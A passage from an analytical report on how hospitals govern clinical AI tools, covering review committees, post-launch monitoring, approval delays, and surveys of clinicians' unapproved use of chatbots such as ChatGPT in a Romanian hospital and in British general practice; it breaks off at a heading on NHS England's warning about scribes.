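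Stanford's assessors ask early on whether a tool is worth having, given the staff and money available, and they can stop a project before anyone builds the model. Duke mainly uses its checkpoints to decide whether a tool is ready for its next step. Stanford's approach should be better at preventing pointless pilots, and Duke's at keeping track of tools already in use. A health system could combine the two, as Stanford partly does by keeping a record of its deployed AI systems.

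Both approaches are harder to apply to a general-purpose tool. A model that predicts arterial disease has one use, but clinicians decide what to ask Scout each time they open it. Joyce and colleagues say that the team introducing such a tool should define its range of uses and test its performance and safety across that range. Duke's separate review of reusable prompts is one way to do this, though most of Scout's saved prompts had not been through that review.

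### Owners, inventories and safety reports

Joyce and colleagues recommend that each tool have two named owners, one who understands the clinical work and one who understands the software. A vendor's product still needs a technology owner inside the hospital. When either person leaves, someone has to reassign the job, or the monitoring reports may go to an inbox that nobody reads.

An inventory of all the organisation's clinical AI tools should list each tool's owners, what it is for, who may use it and under what conditions. The inventory is meant to keep unknown tools out of clinical practice, but a hospital can easily miss an AI feature that arrives as an update to software it already uses. Joyce and colleagues therefore advise asking vendors to disclose updates, especially those that add AI to an existing product.

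Safety reports are supposed to catch problems the earlier steps missed. At Duke, staff who report a patient safety event can flag that an AI tool may have been involved. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the usual investigation, together with the tool's two owners. They record the event's cause, its severity and what they did about it. Dashboards show trends by tool and location, and a separate system collects complaints unrelated to safety, such as those about a confusing screen.

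The flag works only if someone knows that AI was involved. Suppose a hospital doctor discovers that Mr Hale never had the heart attack on his problem list. She may report it as a colleague's mistake, because the entry looks like any other and the scribe's draft is a year old. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that staff may blame such events on the wrong cause, and that patients are unlikely to report them because they rarely see the tools.

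In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops shared standards, published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance encourages broad reporting of safety events. According to Joyce and colleagues, the events it describes include unsafe recommendations, failing or worsening performance, and near misses (errors that could have caused harm but didn't).

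By that standard, an invented aspirin instruction that a doctor deletes before signing is a near miss. Near misses are a valuable source of information about a scribe, but there could be many of them. In the UC Davis pilot, each physician would have had roughly 13 serious ones to report in two months, and few doctors would fill in that many forms. Joyce and colleagues suggest simpler methods, such as a thumbs-down button, but few users of Scout or ChatEHR give feedback.

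These recommendations are informed opinion. Joyce and colleagues based them on an expert workshop and conversations with health systems, and one of the three authors works in Duke's AI governance programme. Their account describes the design of Duke's reporting system, but it doesn't show that the system finds more errors or prevents harm.

### What happens after launch

Stanford's plan for the arterial disease model shows how difficult monitoring can be, even for a tool with a single, definite output. The team can't know that the model wrongly flagged a patient until a year has passed without a diagnosis, and by then a faulty model could have been in use for months. So the team planned to track quicker signs, such as whether the model had flagged the patients who were diagnosed within three months, and whether its inputs and scores had shifted.

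One of the plan's alarms goes off when the average score changes by more than one standard deviation. If this means the standard deviation of individual patients' scores, that is a very large change. Assuming those scores roughly follow a bell curve, an increase of that size would move the average to a score that only about one patient in six exceeded before. Smaller shifts could matter and still not trigger a review.

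Monitoring a scribe is harder in one important respect, because no later event reveals that a note omitted a symptom. A patient with arterial disease usually gets a diagnosis eventually, and the hospital can compare it with the prediction. To find omissions in notes, the hospital has to compare them with recordings of the visits, which it can do only if it has kept some.

It is uncertain how often hospitals do any of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The article concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live. It doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a mechanism.

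Even if the count is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A study may not mention monitoring because its researchers were interested in something else or finished before routine use began. Even if the studies were a random sample, finding no such mechanism in 12 of them would be compatible with up to about 26 per cent of deployments having one. "Oversight" here also seems to mean a structured way for clinicians to report on how a tool is performing, so the finding doesn't imply that clinicians had stopped checking individual outputs.

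*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviews 11 studies of tools that advise clinicians. Only two studies planned in advance to monitor adverse events, and they relied mainly on side effects that patients reported. Four described measures to reduce risk, including human review. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so these studies can't show whether human review changed anything.

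*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that governance after launch exists but is poorly specified and supported by little evidence from routine care. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* examined 77 frameworks and found that most were hard to apply and lacked important parts, such as an oversight mechanism. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on how to monitor these tools, but a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it contained little about which measures to use.

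Practitioners describe a similar gap. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations can't monitor their models continuously. He now runs an AI company, so he may benefit if hospitals share this concern. But his account is consistent with what Joyce and colleagues described at Bryan Health, which had detailed questions for tools before launch but was still defining its criteria for monitoring them afterwards.

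Joyce and colleagues also recommend that hospitals check after launch whether their measures to reduce risk are working. A hospital that approved an AI scribe because doctors would read each note should therefore find out how many errors the doctors miss. It could compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings each month, which would take much less staff time than checking every note twice.

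The results need to lead to a decision. Stanford planned to review the arterial disease model every three months in its first year and decide each time whether to leave it alone, update it or recommend retiring it. If the model was no longer good enough and retraining couldn't fix it, the data science team, the clinicians responsible and the head of the service would meet to decide whether to retire it. If they retired it, staff would archive the model and stop receiving its lists of patients.

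Retiring a scribe would be more disruptive. Doctors would have to write their own notes again, perhaps in clinics that had added appointments because the scribe saved time. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan how staff will work if a tool goes offline. The notes the scribe had drafted would also stay in the record. If the hospital withdrew the scribe because of a fault, it would need a log of those notes to find the patients whose records might be wrong.

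## Where institutional review slows adoption

If Mr Hale's family doctor asks her health system for an ambient scribe, she may wait months for an answer and longer for the software. The health system has to choose a vendor, agree a contract, find the money and connect the product to the EHR, as it would for any software. She will probably blame the governance committee for the delay, even though it may have spent only an hour on her request.

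### Where a request waits

At UCI Health in California, review starts at procurement, when vendors complete a long questionnaire about privacy, bias and how their algorithm works, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers examine the answers before the AI committee considers the proposal. Jefferson, another American health system, has 10 AI subcommittees, and This Week Health's *Less Magic, More Augmentation* reports that a request must clear the subcommittee process before the project office takes it on.

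Vendors may have to answer similar questions several times for the same customer. At UAMS, an academic health system in Arkansas, each division assesses vendors itself under a shared framework, according to TechTarget. UAMS also asks for a contractual guarantee that a vendor won't use its data to retrain a general model. Because the vendor has to agree to such a clause, it can delay a purchase that everyone on the committee supports.

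Budgets can also delay adoption, because a committee may approve a scribe that there is no money to buy. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) explains that a scribe licence is a new cost for the IT department and brings in no revenue, because a scribe isn't medical care that the provider can bill for.

Technical work also slows adoption. Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Closing the Gap Between AI Pilots and Payoff* summarises a survey in which dependence on the EHR was the top barrier to carrying out AI projects. Qventus, the company behind the survey, sells software to hospitals, so it benefits if they don't wait for their EHR vendor. Local testing takes time too. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles had to develop its own testing tools because many vendors couldn't check their products on its data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems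 shift AI governance as use grows*.

Sunny Kumar, a physician and venture capital investor, says in TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* that adoption can take "months or years". He blames requests for proposals, procurement, IT and security clearance, and long sales cycles, but doesn't list AI committees as a cause.

### Measured delays in England

The English National Health Service (NHS) has some measured adoption times, although for software that reads chest scans and doesn't draft text. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed a £21 million programme for 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Contracts were expected by November 2023 and the first clinical use a month later. The researchers studied three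 networks in depth.

| Network | Contract signed | Months late | First clinical use | Months from contract to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | March 2024 | 4 | September 2024 | 6 |
| Second | May 2024 | 6 | July 2024 | 2 |
| Third | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 4 |

The three networks first used the tools 9, 7 and 13 months late, a combined delay of 29 months. Late contracts account for 20 of those months. Across the programme, 24 of the 66 trusts had the tools in clinical use by November 2024, and 43 had them in use by June 2025, 18 months after the planned start.

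Each network had to assess between four and nine bids before the contracts were signed. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or made legal challenges. The networks also lacked the authority to sign for their trusts, which added several more weeks.

After the contracts were signed, staff often had to connect the software separately at each trust because the trusts used different imaging systems. Each trust also had its own process for approving data protection and patient safety. Many would not or could not accept forms written for another trust, and some held approval meetings infrequently. Ramsay and colleagues didn't time these approvals separately from the technical work. Even if the approvals had caused all the delay after signing, late contracts would have caused more than twice as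 much delay.

These proportions may not apply to an American hospital buying a scribe, which doesn't have to coordinate a purchase across several independent organisations.

### How a backlog grows

American evidence about committees is less precise. Elion, which sells market research to health systems, reported in *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand as Project Requests* (November 2025) that AI submissions outpace committee decisions by nearly 3 to 2. It found that most systems receive four to six submissions a month, and half reach fewer than three decisions. Elion interviewed leaders from more than 20 prominent health systems and ran a survey, but didn't state in its announcement how many systems answered. It also sells a $695 guide to AI governance, so it benefits if hospitals believe they are falling behind.

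Suppose that a new committee receives six requests a month and decides four, the ratio Elion reports. Two relations describe what happens:

requests waiting = (requests per month − decisions per month) × months

wait for a new request = requests waiting ÷ decisions per month

After a year, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one will take six months to reach the front, even if the committee needs only an afternoon to discuss it. If the committee then speeds up to six decisions a month, the queue stays at 24 and a new request waits four months. To clear the backlog within another year, the committee would have to decide eight requests a month.

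A real queue may grow more slowly, because staff withdraw requests or stop making them. Some of the demand may also have been an initial rush, since many of the committees were only 12 to 18 months old. But demand shows little sign of easing at Inova Health in Virginia. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month.

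More frequent meetings may not help much. Two-thirds of the systems Elion surveyed involve at least 15 people in governance, but more than three-quarters dedicate the equivalent of two or fewer full-time staff to it. If those staff prepare every case, a committee that meets twice as often will soon run out of cases to decide. Many well-organised systems are also short of money. In a 2025 survey of finance leaders by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, only 18 per cent reported a mature AI programme, and only half of those said they had enough resources to put AI tools into use.

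Stanford's data science team has published its own capacity. Callahan and colleagues report that in 2024 it had enough staff to complete one assessment a month. They used Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

assessments in progress = assessments completed per month × months each one takes

The team estimated that to complete twelve assessments a year, it would need to work on two at a time, which implies about two months for each. Each of the three stages in a full review counts as one assessment, so twelve are enough to fully review four tools if the team rejects none along the way. That fits its goal of three to five deployments a year, but it's far below the rate at which Inova adds AI features.

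The two-month figure is a planning estimate, not a measured waiting time. At Duke, the security and governance reviews of Scout took four months, although Duke's own staff had built the tool. Published measurements of how long decisions take or what reviews cost are hard to find. More advice has been published on how to organise a review. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found 19 governance frameworks, but only six of the documents describing them came from primary studies.

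### CommonSpirit and Intermountain

At CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, one committee reviews proposed uses of AI and has rejected 17 of them. Its 25 members cover technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. The committee also dropped the vendor of CommonSpirit's ambient scribe during a contract renegotiation because the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data. Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, described these decisions at a conference of the American Hospital Association, which reported them in *Avoiding Missteps*.

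The committee can say no, even to an existing CommonSpirit supplier. It is harder to judge whether the committee was right to refuse, because the report names neither the vendor nor the rejected uses. The report also doesn't suggest that the committee is slow, since it describes the response to the scribe vendor as swift. If the committee approved all 260 of CommonSpirit's active AI tools, its 17 refusals amount to about 6 per cent of its decisions.

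At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics, chief executive Rob Allen added responsibility for AI to the charter of every existing board committee rather than creating a separate AI committee. Teams drawn from several departments evaluate, approve and introduce AI tools in their own area, and aim to decide on each idea within 30 days. Kaiser Permanente (2026) also advocates adding AI review to hospitals' existing checks on new technology.

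Under Intermountain's arrangement, a request for a scribe doesn't have to wait behind requests for billing software. The AHA's report gives the 30-day target but no figures on whether the teams meet it. Dividing the work among several teams shortens the wait only if together they can make more decisions than a single team could. If every team needs the same two privacy specialists, requests will queue for those specialists instead.

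Thirty days is too short for months of silent testing like NYU Langone's, so a "go" at Intermountain may mean permission to start a pilot. Doctors would then wait considerably longer than 30 days for the tool. The teams also introduce the tools they approve, which makes their oversight less independent.

Review by a small group isn't necessarily faster. Montefiore Health System in New York gave a small group the power to make quick decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*. This created a bottleneck when people focused on clinical care and people focused on financial return reached different conclusions. Montefiore then brought everyone into the same room.

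### Nadkarni's argument about general-purpose AI

Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told TechTarget that hospitals built AI governance for predictive models, with committees reviewing "one use case at a time", and that this doesn't work for generative AI. He said hospitals need to deploy it much faster to meet staff demand.

A model that predicts sepsis does one thing, and a committee can compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. A doctor with a general-purpose assistant might use it in one morning to shorten a letter, summarise a guideline and draft a leaflet. No committee could review each of those uses in advance. Duke's staff saved 752 prompts for reuse in Scout, and reviewing them all at Stanford's rate of one assessment a month would take more than 60 years.

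Nadkarni is right that hospitals can't review every use separately, but that doesn't mean they should deploy these tools faster. High demand shows that staff want the tools, but it isn't evidence that the tools are accurate enough for what staff will do with them.

Mount Sinai is responding by expanding secure access to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini through employees' normal login. This gives the hospital some control over where patients' data go. It does much less to ensure that answers are correct, because catching errors depends mainly on the person reading them. A hospital that stops reviewing individual uses relies more on these readers, and in the MedStar simulation, readers missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

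Mount Sinai still reviews higher-risk tools in detail. A separate team, called an assurance lab, tests them for performance, bias and possible harm before launch and monitors them afterwards. In practice, these tools take a slower route to launch than general assistants do.

A vendor can change a generative tool after the committee has approved it, which is another weakness of single approvals that Nadkarni's argument doesn't address. In their Hyperscribe study, Shah and colleagues describe a process in which the company tests each proposed change in a controlled experiment before release, then monitors users' feedback, technical performance and cost. This process suits changing software better than a single approval does, but it adds to the reviewers' work.

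### Remedies for slow review

Some health systems sort requests by risk so that the committee spends its time on the riskiest. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory's AI chief ready for agents* that a single committee can become a "choke point". Emory encourages clinical specialties to govern their own tools, but refers a decision upwards if it involves tools that deal with patients autonomously, software agents that carry out tasks, conflicts of interest or unauthorised use, among other triggers. In the earlier example, if specialties decided two of the six monthly requests themselves, the committee could keep up with the other four.

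It is difficult to decide which tools are low-risk. None of those triggers obviously applies to a scribe that drafts a note for a doctor to sign, although physicians at UC Davis found potentially serious errors in 5.3 per cent of drafts. A hospital might well classify a scribe as low-risk because a doctor reads every note, but it would then be shortening its review because of a safeguard it hasn't tested. A hospital that sorts tools by risk should first ask how much harm an uncorrected draft could do.

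Approving a platform instead of each use can save a lot of repeated work. The hospital has to establish only once where the data go, who can log in, and what the contract allows. But it can't know in advance how well the platform will do every task. Duke's staff did not discover that Scout added up drug doses wrongly until they tested a discharge summary task. Because Scout is a platform, Duke could then apply its new rule on doses to all of it at once.

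A hospital could also approve a platform with limits. Judy Molenaar, chief information security officer of the health data company Surescripts, described this approach at a 2026 conference. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) reports that she favours telling employees which models they can use, for what purposes and in which computing environments. A hospital might let staff use its general AI assistant to draft letters but not to calculate doses. Such a rule is quick to write, but someone still has to check whether staff follow it.

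Shared evaluations could spare hospitals from each doing the same tests, but the English programme suggests they remove only some of the duplicated work. Suppliers first had to meet national requirements on medical devices, data protection and cyber security. Each network then chose one product for all its trusts, and experienced networks shared their documents with the others. But the trusts still repeated much of the approval work because they insisted on using their own forms. One network avoided connecting the software separately at each trust because it had already standardised its IT systems.

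Callahan and colleagues support a proposal for a national network of laboratories to test healthcare AI in the United States. A laboratory could measure how often an AI scribe records a physical examination that never happened, and hundreds of hospitals could use the result. Each hospital would still need to test the scribe with its own interpreters, accents and EHR. The laboratory would also have to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

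Hospitals can also speed up a review without making it less thorough. Ramsay and colleagues report that one trust's clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to assess the list of hazards, which led to faster approval. Staff said dedicated project managers made an important difference because they arranged meetings and knew whom to ask. Without one, healthcare staff did this work alongside their usual jobs. Mount Sinai is testing commercial software to help with its evaluations. Robbie Freeman, its chief digital transformation officer, told TechTarget that the software can shorten the process but can't yet automate it.

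### The case for taking longer

Duke's experience with Scout is a good argument for patience. Testers found its dosing and search faults when fewer than 900 people had used it. If Duke had opened it to more than 8,000 accounts in January instead of July, many more clinicians could have encountered both faults. The months before launch were useful because people were testing Scout, whereas a five-month wait for an hour's discussion adds no scrutiny beyond that hour.

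There is little direct evidence that slow reviews have prevented harm. Stanford held back four of its first six proposals, but largely because of cost and scale. CommonSpirit's committee stopped a vendor from using patient data on terms it considered unacceptable, though nobody knows what the vendor would have done with the data.

A fast review is most likely to miss errors that are rare or easy to overlook. Allen described a summarisation tool at Intermountain that turned a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". If a tool makes a certain kind of error in one draft in 100, a team that reads 50 drafts has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The team would need to read about 300 drafts to have a 95 per cent chance, and would still have to recognise the error.

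Who reviews a tool matters, as well as how long the review takes. In the American Medical Association's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, Margaret Lozovatsky, a paediatrician at the association, recalls a tool her hospital had just introduced to predict patients' risk of death. It gave a risk of 85 per cent for a six-month-old who was doing fine and needed only a couple of days of oxygen. She uses the case to argue that hospitals need physicians to help assess AI tools.

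A year-long trial can also fail to show how many errors doctors miss in AI-generated notes. MultiCare Health System in Washington state compared three AI scribes in a trial with about 550 clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy*. The health system measured time in the record, after-hours work, productivity, billing codes and burnout. South Shore Health in Massachusetts is deliberately slowing its adoption of AI and requires teams to decide in advance how they will judge a clinical tool. But in Becker's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*, its chief information officer describes measuring scribes by documentation time, after-hours work and effects on billing. Neither article mentions counting errors in the notes.

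If an AI scribe saves 22 minutes a day, as in the Wisconsin trial, each clinician loses roughly 45 hours during a six-month wait for approval. AI features that vendors add to existing software don't go through a committee, according to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026). A slow committee may therefore hold up the tools that doctors have asked for while others arrive without review. Some doctors will not wait and will use unapproved tools that nobody at their hospital has tested.

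## Unapproved chatbots in a Romanian hospital and British general practice

Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is clinical use of an AI tool that the clinician's institution has not approved. Hospitals can't easily count it because doctors can open ChatGPT on their own phones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys, which usually cover who uses the tools but rarely how carefully people check the results. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey at the Pius Brînzeu hospital in Timișoara, the largest referral hospital in western Romania.

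### Weekly use in Timișoara

Between January and March 2026, the researchers invited all 315 eligible physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training), nurses and public health specialists to take part. They received 145 replies and analysed 126, or 40 per cent of those invited. Fifty-six of the 126 (44.4 per cent) used generative AI at least once a week to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents. Another 23 had used it less than once a week in the previous three months.

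People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. But even if only those 56 of the 315 used AI weekly, that would be 18 per cent.

Among the weekly users, 89.3 per cent used ChatGPT, 30.4 per cent Google's Gemini and 19.6 per cent Microsoft Copilot. They mostly used these tools for referral or discharge letters (78.6 per cent), discharge summaries (69.6 per cent) and translation (62.5 per cent).

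A consumer chatbot is a riskier way to write a discharge summary than a tool such as Scout or ChatEHR, because it has no access to the patient's record. It works only from what the clinician types or pastes, so if she leaves out the page that lists Mr Hale's allergy, the draft can't include it. The hospital also has no log of what the chatbot wrote. Duke can trace the people who may have received a faulty answer from Scout, but the Timișoara hospital would struggle to do the same for chatbot output from a resident's phone.

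Residents were by far the heaviest users, with 29 of 36 using AI weekly, compared with 12 of 34 senior physicians and 9 of 36 nurses. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that in Romania physicians write the discharge summaries and referral letters, while nurses mostly fill in structured forms.

### How much of the text they checked

Weekly users said they checked an average of 70.3 per cent of the AI text line by line before putting it in the record. The question was what percentage of the text they checked against the source information. A doctor who checks every drug and diagnosis but skims the rest might answer 70 per cent, and so might one who checks seven letters in ten and signs the other three unread. The survey results don't distinguish between these two habits, although the second is much riskier.

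Line-by-line checking also doesn't guarantee that the reader finds the errors. Suppose errors are equally common in checked and unchecked text, and nobody corrects any in the unchecked 30 per cent. If clinicians caught every error in the rest, 30 per cent of all errors would still reach the record. If they missed two-thirds of the errors in the checked text, as physicians did with faulty replies in the MedStar simulation, about 77 per cent would. The figure could be lower if users concentrate their checking on the riskiest passages, which Stoiacovici and colleagues consider possible.

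The 70 per cent is also the users' own estimate. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and nobody compared the documents with the patients' records.

Thirty-six of the 56 weekly users (64.3 per cent) had found at least one clinically relevant error in AI text. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record uncorrected. The definition included omissions and invented findings but not mistakes of style.

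Users were asked whether they had ever found such an error, so this figure isn't an error rate. If a resident drafts five documents a week for 50 weeks and has a one in 250 chance of noticing a serious error in each, she has a 63 per cent chance of noticing at least one. The survey result could therefore mean that serious errors are quite rare, or that they are common but users seldom notice them.

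Users who had found an error reported checking 74.1 per cent of the text, compared with 63.5 per cent for those who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that people check more carefully after finding an error. But people who check more will also find more errors, even if finding one doesn't change how much they check. Some of the 20 users who reported no errors may have missed them.

### What the correlation with trust shows

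Users who trusted the accuracy of AI text more tended to check less of it. Spearman's ρ, which compares how people rank on two scales, was −0.31. A value of −1 would mean that more trusting users always checked less, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.53 to −0.06, so the relationship could be fairly strong or almost absent.

Part of the correlation comes from the way the researchers measured trust. Two of the five items on their scale were about checking: whether the respondent would trust an AI discharge summary after a brief read-through, and whether AI text needs checking word by word. Doctors who believe in careful checking score lower on these items, which lowers their trust score, so some negative correlation between trust and reported checking is almost inevitable. A correlation using only the other three items would be more informative,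 but the researchers don't report one.

The rest of the correlation has several possible causes. Trust may make people check less, as automation bias would predict. But people who check less also see fewer errors, and may therefore come to trust the tool. Trust and checking may also both depend on the task, since a user who mostly summarises research papers may have less reason to check than one who writes discharge summaries. Because nobody looked for errors in the finished documents, the correlation can't show that users who trusted the tool more missed more errors.

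### Users and their colleagues

The table compares the weekly users with everyone else in the survey, including the 23 occasional users.

| | Weekly users (56) | Others (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32.5 | 41.5 |
| Minutes of documentation a day | 128 | 115 |
| Formal AI training | 34% | 20% |
| Aware of guidance from the institution | 20% | 21% |
| Knowledge of AI, self-rated (0–100) | 66.3 | 51.8 |
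| Trust in accuracy (0–100) | 44.4 | 31.6 |
| Perceived usefulness (0–100) | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| Concerned about factual errors | 73% | 77% |
| Concerned about confidentiality | 30% | 66% |
| Afraid of legal liability | 25% | 50% |
| Think patients should be told about AI use | 54% | 51% |

The users' average trust score was below the middle of the scale, and they worried about factual errors nearly as much as their colleagues did. The two groups differed much more in their concern about confidentiality and liability.

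*Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Public Health Practice* (Stoiacovici, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference among 93 staff at the same hospital and its university. Those who used any kind of AI tool scored 58.4 out of 100 for concern about the law, compared with 71.2 for those who didn't. The difference in both surveys may be because worried staff avoid the tools, or because people worry less after using them without trouble.

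Weekly users in the documentation survey estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day. They also felt less burdened by documentation than other respondents, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, profession, workload and other factors. With only 56 users, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Training and use

Nineteen of the 33 people with formal AI training used AI weekly (58 per cent), compared with 37 of the 93 without it (40 per cent). Among people of similar age, profession and attitudes to AI, those with training had 2.65 times the odds of weekly use, but the confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 10.35. The data are compatible with somewhat less use among trained people, no difference, or much more use.

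The researchers conclude that training was not independently associated with use. They analysed whether people used AI each week, so this finding is not evidence about whether training improves checking. A course could make all users much more careful without changing how many there are, or persuade more people to use AI without improving their checking.

Even the result about use is hard to interpret. A course might change people's use of AI by changing how much they trust it, and the analysis removes that effect by comparing people with the same level of trust. The training could be any structured course on AI in healthcare that lasted at least four hours, whether or not it covered checking.

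Stoiacovici and colleagues call verification a "trainable" behaviour, which is plausible, but their study didn't test it. They could have compared the share of text checked by the 19 trained and 37 untrained users, but they report no such comparison. A better test would be to assign clinicians to training at random and count how many planted errors each group caught.

### Whether the hospital allowed it

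Stoiacovici and colleagues don't say whether the hospital had forbidden, permitted or ignored this use. Only 26 of the 126 respondents (21 per cent) knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI, and they weren't asked what it contained. Seventy-three respondents (58 per cent) were concerned that there was no institutional policy.

The hospital may have had guidance that most staff never saw, or it may have had none and the 26 were thinking of something else, perhaps advice from the university. Either way, most of these clinicians decided for themselves whether to use ChatGPT and how carefully to check it. It's reasonable to call the use unsupervised, but there isn't enough evidence to say that staff broke a rule.

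The study covers one hospital, so its figures may not apply elsewhere in Romania, but it shows that a hospital can't assume its staff are waiting for an approved tool.

### Patient details in a consumer chatbot

A hospital's policy also matters under European data protection law, mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR applies to information about any identifiable person and gives health data extra protection. *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare* (Tănase, Zaharia and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements including a lawful basis for using the data, openness about that use, security, and limits on how much data an organisation uses and for what purpose.

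Suppose a resident pastes Mr Hale's hospital notes into her personal ChatGPT account to draft his discharge summary. The hospital collected those notes to treat him, and it needs a lawful basis for passing them to a technology company. It would normally also need a contract that limits what the company may do with them, which her personal account doesn't provide. Mr Hale doesn't know that the company has his notes, and the hospital probably doesn't either.

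Removing his name helps, but his age, his admission dates and his brother's heart attack at 50 could together still identify him. The resident could instead ask the chatbot for a blank template and fill in the details herself, which would avoid the problem but save her less time.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, reports that an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) identifies the employee as a family doctor's assistant and adds that the company behind the chatbot stored the data and could have used them to train its software.

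According to the Dutch authority, it is a data breach if employees enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's rules, and the employer must in many cases report it to the authority and to the people affected. If the employer's policy allows the practice, it isn't a breach, but it is often still unlawful. A hospital therefore can't solve the problem just by giving permission. It could, however, get the provider to agree not to store what staff enter, and tell staff which data they may use.

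A hospital with no rules doesn't clearly fit either description. The authority defines a breach as access to personal data without permission or intent, and a hospital that has never considered ChatGPT is unlikely to have intended OpenAI to receive its patients' notes. But this is an inference from a press release, and a Romanian court or regulator might disagree.

It is also unclear whether the Timișoara staff disclosed anything they shouldn't have, because the survey didn't ask whether they entered identifiable details. Some users may have worried less about confidentiality because they removed those details first. Others may not have known that the companies can keep the text. Ignorance of the GDPR itself is probably only part of the explanation, since 69.7 per cent of the 109 Romanian healthcare staff surveyed by Tănase and colleagues said they were familiar with it. (The EU AI Act doesn't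 govern this kind of informal use by individual clinicians, according to Stoiacovici and colleagues.)

Reports of such breaches appear to be increasing. NL Times' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks* says the Dutch authority had counted dozens of breaches involving AI chatbots in less than a year. The breaches occurred in all kinds of workplaces, and the authority can count only the cases someone noticed and reported.

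A clinician's check of the draft does not protect patients against this, because Mr Hale's notes are already on the company's servers by the time the resident has a summary to read. Correcting or deleting the summary does not get the notes back.

### British general practitioners

Two surveys of British general practitioners (GPs) show how common these tools are outside hospitals. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher et al., 2024) reports a February 2024 survey of 1,006 GPs, of whom 205, or one in five, had ever used a generative AI tool in any aspect of clinical practice. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström et al., 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 GPs, of whom 249, or one in four, had used such tools.

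The increase may not reflect greater use of chatbots. In the second survey, 44 of the 249 users named Heidi Health, an ambient scribe. If all 44 used nothing else, 205 GPs would have used other tools, the same as the total from the year before. Some of the 44 probably used ChatGPT as well, so chatbot use may have grown a little.

ChatGPT was the most popular tool in both surveys, named by 71 per cent of users in the second. The most common task was writing documentation after appointments (35 per cent of users). Users also asked for possible diagnoses (27 per cent) and treatment options (24 per cent), which may leave the GP with no draft to sign.

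These figures aren't directly comparable with the 44.4 per cent in Timișoara. The British surveys counted anyone who had ever used the tools for any clinical purpose, while the Romanian one counted weekly use for documents. The British respondents also came from an online network for doctors and received a £7.50 voucher, so they may have been keener on technology than other GPs.

In the 2025 survey, 95 per cent of the 1,005 GPs who responded had received no training from their employer on generative AI. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite this as the share of users without training, but it includes GPs who did not use the tools. Only 52 GPs had received training, so at least 197 of the 249 users (79 per cent) had not. The question covered only training provided by employers, so some may have taken a course elsewhere.

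Few employers had taken a clear position. Eleven per cent of GPs said their employer had encouraged the use of generative AI, and 3 per cent said it was prohibited. The question doesn't suit the 44 per cent of respondents who were partners, because partners generally own and run their practices and have no employer to ask about using ChatGPT. Their practices are still responsible for patients' data.

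The 35 GPs who reported a ban were more likely to use the tools than those who reported none. Practices may have introduced bans because staff were already using the tools, and users are probably more likely to know the rules. Blease and colleagues also ran several such comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. The difference therefore does not show that bans encourage use, but some of the 35 GPs had used generative AI, either under a ban or before it began.

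Neither survey reports how much GPs checked or how many errors they found. In 2025, 71 per cent of users said the tools reduced their work burden, but a GP could save time either because the drafts were good or because she didn't read them closely.

### NHS England's warning about scribes

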